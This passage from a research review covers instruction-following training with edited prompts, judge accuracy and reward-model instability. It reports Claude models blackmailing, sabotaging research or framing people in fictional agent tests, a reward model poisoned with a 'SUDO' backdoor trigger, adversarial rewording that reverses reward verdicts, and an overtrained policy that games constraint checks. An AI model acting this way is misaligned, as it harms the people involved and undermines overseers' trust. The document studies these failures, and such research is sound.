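| only one of the prompts | 55% | 5% |
| both prompts | 41% | 46% |

In the remaining cases, the judge finds no difference between the prompts, and the pipeline discards the pair. When the response satisfies only one prompt, about 9% of the pairs the pipeline keeps have the wrong label. When it satisfies both, the judge rejects it under exactly one prompt 46% of the time ($2 \times 0.36 \times 0.64$), and the policy trains on a difference that doesn't exist. This could be a serious problem for soft constraints, because a response will often remain acceptable after a small change to the tone or purpose in the prompt. But these error rates come from checkable constraints, and a judge may do better or worse on tone.

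Judges can be very accurate when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini to check whether machine-edited prompts still matched the code that would grade the responses. They included that code in the judge's instructions, whereas a judge of friendliness would have no such code to check against. The judge caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors. On IFEval's 541 original prompts, its precision was 90.0%, and many of the prompts it flagged turned out to be flawed or ambiguous.

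Users also have requirements they never state, such as that an answer be true and harmless. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports how often four reward models chose the better response on each count. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 87% on RewardBench 2, chose correctly in 61.9% of 2,312 pairs about harmlessness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, it chose the truthful answer only 28.4% of the time.

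A score that far below 50% suggests a systematic problem, possibly in part with the labels. The study labeled a model-written answer as the worse one if an automatic measure rated it too different from the reference answers, so a true answer in unusual words could count as false. Noisy human labels may also have lowered the harmlessness score. Even so, it would be risky to use these reward models to evaluate edits about truth or harm.

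Training a model to meet stated constraints can make it worse at meeting unstated ones. One prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues combines a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices with requirements for at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted text. The response they print from an overtrained policy only repeats the keywords in bold.

The team tried to prevent this by adding a general reward model. A response that passed a constraint check earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. With the reward model, the policy scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 33.5 before training and well above the 21.3 without the reward model. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 without the reward model, so most of the gain on new constraints was lost. This policy trained for 1,100 steps, which may be fewer than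 in the main run.

An unstated requirement can't be edited directly, but an edit can change the situation that implies it. For example, adding "my daughter is six" to a question about the sky implies that the answer should use simpler language. Pitis and colleagues' reward model learned to apply implied criteria of this kind, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test criteria, so the result is weaker evidence about what real users leave unstated.

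### Combinations of constraints

If a prompt has $n$ constraints with two settings each, such as short or long, and prose or a list, there are $2^n$ possible specifications. Edits that each change one constraint in a single prompt reach only $n$ of the others. With 5 constraints, that is 5 edits for 32 specifications. With 20, the maximum in MOSAIC, a benchmark that Goldstein and colleagues describe, it is 20 edits for 1,048,576.

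If a model handled every constraint separately, $n$ edits could be enough, because learning each one would also teach all the combinations. But single edits can't show that a model does this. Let $m_1$ be $+1$ if a response satisfies the first constraint and $-1$ if it doesn't, and define $m_2$ in the same way for the second. Two reward models could score responses like this:

| Constraints satisfied | $m_1 + m_2$ | $m_1 \times m_2$ |
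|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | −2 | 1 |

When an edit breaks one constraint, both models score the original prompt 2 points higher than the edited one, so their losses are identical. When an edit breaks both constraints, the model on the left lowers the score by 4 points, but the model on the right doesn't lower it at all, so it gives a short list the full score when the prompt asks for long prose. A real model is unlikely to learn exactly this rule, but the example shows why some edits should change two constraints at once, as the reversed prompts of Huang and colleagues often do.

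Most constraints can also take more than two values. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length requirement and tried "at least", "at most" and "around" with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 words, which gives 228 versions of each prompt. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail on many prompts, and "around" gave the least stable results. Training on a handful of limits may therefore leave the model unreliable at the limits in between.

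Pyatkin and colleagues found that policies trained on up to five or six constraints per prompt did better on IFEval and IFBench than those trained on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Kim and colleagues, however, found that in preference training, prompts of moderate difficulty generalized best. The results may differ because preference training needs a good response to each prompt, and good responses become scarce as constraints are added.

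When Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses to prompts with up to five constraints, five models satisfied every constraint in 6% to 26% of cases. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. Training on preference data built from these responses will mostly teach models to follow the simplest specifications.

The decline in these figures could come almost entirely from multiplying the chances of satisfying each constraint, so it doesn't prove that the constraints interfered with each other. If prompts with one to five constraints were equally common, and the models satisfied each constraint 44% of the time regardless of whether they satisfied the others, 57% of the fully correct cases would have one constraint and 2% would have five.

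IFEval++ provides better evidence of interference. Dong and colleagues built it by writing nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint, and three change a constraint, or change the task if the constraint has no adjustable value. Responses to prompts with an added constraint still only have to pass the original checks. The table shows the percentage of groups in which a model passed every prompt.

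| | Original only | Original and 3 rewordings | Original and 3 with an added constraint | Original and 3 with a changed constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

All four models did worse when a constraint was added to the prompt than when the prompt was reworded, even though the checks didn't cover the added constraint. The extra constraint must have made the original ones harder to satisfy.

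The last column looks worse than it is, because passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one, even if no variant is harder than the original. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures cluster on particular requests.

All of these tests only list constraints that must hold together. Other prompts set out steps in order, or make a requirement depend on a condition, such as "if the customer is angry, apologize first". *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies IFEval as containing only simple lists of constraints, and CFBench as also containing ordered steps. An edit to a condition could change several requirements at once, and a model doesn't learn to handle that from edits to a simple list.

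### When requirements conflict

Constraint benchmarks are of little use for studying conflicts between requirements, because researchers usually remove those conflicts. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of constraints that contradict each other and never combined them in training. For IFBench, they also checked by hand for prompts where a model could satisfy the task or the constraint but not both.

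Some prompts still had a milder conflict between the constraint and the quality of the response. One IFBench-style request asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, which rules out most good summaries. The team asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses to such prompts while ignoring the constraint. The policy before reinforcement learning got higher ratings, while the trained policy satisfied more constraints. The prompt doesn't specify how much quality the user would give up to satisfy the constraint, so neither policy is simply better at following instructions.

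When a system prompt and a user disagree, judging a response requires a rule about which has priority. Suppose the system prompt has priority and requires under 50 words, while the user asks for at least 100. A 40-word answer is then right. If the two requirements are swapped, a 120-word answer is right, even though the prompt contains the same words. A crossed set built from this swap would train a policy to use the source of a requirement, because vocabulary alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

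Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues come fairly close to this design in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train an Anthropic model to respond safely to harmful requests. In some training tasks, they kept the user's message fixed, wrote a more varied system prompt and added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. Some system prompts described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable. With these tasks in the mixture, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on tests in which it acted as an agent and could do something unethical. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible.

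### Rewording that should change nothing

A model should respond to a changed requirement and ignore a change that affects only the wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 short questions that required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The table shows how often nine models complied with four versions of the requirement.

| Wording | Compliance |
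|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Negative wording can't fully explain the lower compliance, because the third version is affirmative and did almost as badly as the fourth. Confusion about the meaning doesn't explain it either. Five human annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but compliance with it was 12.2 points lower than with the plainest wording.

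On another task, the models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time under the plain wording and 44.3% when the wording began with what to avoid. With a seventh model included, the share of responses without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. The models may have taken the word "avoid" as a sign that the keyword was forbidden. Training on both "include" and "avoid" constraints is meant to remove surface cues of this kind. But the avoidance wording raised compliance from 13.1% to 20.6% when the models had to reply only in JSON with certain fields.

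The top-ranked model also changed with the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain wording but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first.

Rewording did much less harm in IFEval++, where GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues asked for natural rewordings of whole prompts, while Zhan and colleagues chose some awkward constructions and a task that models often fail anyway, and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. But some reasoning models have trouble with ordinary paraphrases. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which combines the weights of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one, found that the original reasoning model lost accuracy on 600 paraphrased IFEval prompts, while the combined model did slightly better on them than on the original prompts.

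Edited training prompts should therefore vary in wording as well as in requirements. Dong and colleagues tested something similar by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new variants of IFEval prompts, with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that passed the checks. The share of IFEval++ groups in which the fine-tuned model passed all ten prompts rose steadily to above 45%. Training for the same number of steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered that share slightly. But the training variants and the test prompts were built from the same 541 prompts, and the team removed only exact matches, so the result shows improvement only on prompts very similar to those used in training.

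### Reward models that reverse their verdicts

Reward models can be unstable in the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* started only from pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked correctly, then kept the prompt fixed and reworded both responses to reverse the ranking. The method found the words with the most influence on the score, used GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. Across four reward models, it reversed 31% to 53% of the harmlessness rankings and 28% to 64% of the truthfulness rankings.

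These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so random rewording would reverse far fewer verdicts. Some of the reversals may also be reasonable. In one example, a careful reply to someone who drinks to feel better became a breezy one that opens with "Wow", which a person might well like less. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one also reversed 24% to 99% of verdicts. This result is harder to interpret because a warning that an answer may be misleading may carry real information.

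The clearest failure was in one of the four reward models, which had been trained on data with 10% of the examples poisoned to plant a trigger. Adding the single word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed at least 92% of its correct verdicts. The word has nothing to do with what the user wants, yet this reaction would count in the model's favor on a test that measured only sensitivity to the prompt.

Training on response-fixed pairs wouldn't directly fix a reward model that overreacts to the wording of responses. Both sides of a pair contain the same response, so a bonus for a particular phrase cancels, as a length bonus does. Correcting the problem requires pairs of differently worded responses to the same prompt, labeled as ties when the responses are equally good.

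The study instead left the reward models unchanged and trained a small correction to their scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the correction restored 81.3% of the harmlessness verdicts that added phrases had reversed. For phrases absent from its training, it restored 68.7%. It restored only 20.5% of the verdicts that rewording had reversed, so a fix for one kind of irrelevant change may do little for another.

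### From close cases to the general rule

Edited prompts are close variations on a few situations, and a model can improve on such cases without learning the rule behind them. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model works as an agent with a goal and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

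The team generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing unethical. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the training responses with Anthropic's preference model was even less effective, and the team thinks this model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in such scenarios. Judge errors seem to have reached the training data here, on a requirement that code can't check.

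Misbehaviour fell sharply, to about 3%, when the responses explained the ethical reasons for the decision, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The team obtained these responses by adding instructions about values to the system prompt, then removed the instructions before training. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

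This is a warning for training on edited prompts, but the two kinds of data differ. All 10,000 examples showed the model declining an unethical opportunity, so a rule as narrow as "decline in scenes like this" would fit them all. A crossed set would also include a nearly identical scene in which the same action was legitimate, for example because the person affected had agreed to it. The model would then have to use the detail that changed. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, so we don't know whether it would have improved the audits.

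A dataset much less like the test did help. In each example, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave and why. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

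The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%. Reasons alone probably don't explain the better audits, because the test-like data had reasons too. The advice data differed from the test-like data in its situations, its length and how the team wrote it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Joshi and He found that more types of edit improved transfer in text classifiers, which is independent evidence that breadth helps.

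Explaining the reason for a requirement may be less useful when the requirement is an exact constraint. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to sabotage, so it can guide a model in a situation it has never seen, but knowing why a user wants 50 words doesn't help a model keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The IFBench results suggest using a greater variety of edits for exact constraints. For honesty or tone, the reason may be worth including in the response.
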